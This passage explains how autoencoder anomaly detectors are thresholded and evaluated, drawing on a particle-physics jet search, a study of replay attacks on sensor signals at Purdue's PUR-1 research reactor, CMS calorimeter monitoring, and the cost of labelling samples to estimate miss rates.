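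If a known variable affects the scores, engineers can make the threshold depend on it. Vami describes a search that used a VAE's reconstruction error to find unusual pairs of jets in collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018. Pairs with a high combined mass are rare, and a single threshold would flag many of them just because they are rare. The physicists therefore estimated the threshold as a function of mass and kept the most anomalous 1%. They found no significant excess.

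### Replayed signals at a research reactor

Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) used recorded signals from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*. In the attack they simulated, an intruder records sensor readings during steady operation and plays them back during an emergency shutdown, so that the operators believe the reactor is still at power. They repeated a 20-second recording five times over the shutdown, in one to six of nine signals. Each replayed signal looks normal by itself, and only its relation to the others is wrong.

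The autoencoder was trained on all but a few of 47 complete operating cycles, each about an hour and a half long, and then adjusted on 24 recorded emergency shutdowns. Every second, it reconstructs the last ten seconds of all nine signals. The threshold for an abnormal error, θ = 0.15, was chosen by looking at the distribution of errors on normal data, without fitting a curve.

The table gives the share of time steps the detector classified correctly in records of about 800 seconds, for a normal shutdown and three of the attacks.

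| θ | Normal | One signal replayed | Two signals | Six signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 98% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

These figures measure accuracy over all 800 seconds, not the share of the attack detected. The attack takes up only 100 of those seconds, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 87.5%. If the false-alarm rate is the same in the attacked record as in the normal one, the detector caught 80% to 97% of the one-signal attack at θ = 0.15, but only 10% to 25% at θ = 0.20.

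The false-alarm rate on the normal record is 3% at a threshold of 0.15 and 2% at 0.20. Vasili and colleagues write that engineers would normally choose the threshold from normal data alone, since the attacks are unknown in advance. An engineer who did so could easily have chosen 0.20 for its slightly lower false-alarm rate, although it misses most of the simplest attack. Vasili and colleagues could see this only because they had made the attacks themselves.

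A false-alarm rate of 3% would burden a control room, but it applies to shutdowns, where the errors are largest. Errors during steady operation were very low. Alarms go first to a second program, which estimates how much each signal contributes to the error by comparing it with its expected course during a shutdown. This program identified every replayed signal for at least 95% of its duration. In the first seconds of the shutdown, when the autoencoder raised an alarm but the signals had not yet diverged, the program attributed the error to none of them. This check works only for events whose normal course is known.

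The detector also depends on some signals staying genuine. In every test, the three signals that show whether the control rods are moving were left genuine, so the replayed signals could conflict with them. If an intruder replayed all nine signals, the autoencoder's input would look like ordinary steady operation, except at the joins between repetitions, and no threshold on its error would help.

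### Looking for misses in operation

The CMS ECAL Collaboration (2023), in *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection System for Online Data Quality Monitoring*, used an autoencoder to monitor the health of the experiment's electromagnetic calorimeter, which measures the energy of electrons and photons. In live use, it found problems that the existing checks had missed. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection System for Data Quality Monitoring in the CMS ECAL* describes the system as part of the experiment's online monitoring. Comparing the autoencoder with the existing checks can reveal faults that only one of them caught, but not faults that both missed.

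Known rare events give another partial check. The CMS Collaboration reports that AXOL1TL's selection contains a clear signal from the Z boson, a heavy and fairly rare particle, although the network was not trained to look for it. Physicists can also pass simulated new particles through the trigger and count how many it accepts. These tests measure the miss rate only for particles that somebody has thought of, while the triggers are meant to catch particles that nobody has. As of September 2026, physicists had not yet searched the collected events for new particles.

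The direct way to measure how many invalid inputs the detector misses is to label a random sample of the inputs it accepted, but this can take a lot of labelling. If one camera frame in 1,000 is invalid and the detector catches 77% of them with 5% false alarms, about one accepted frame in 4,100 is invalid. Finding ten misses would take about 41,000 labelled frames, and the count would still be uncertain by about a third.
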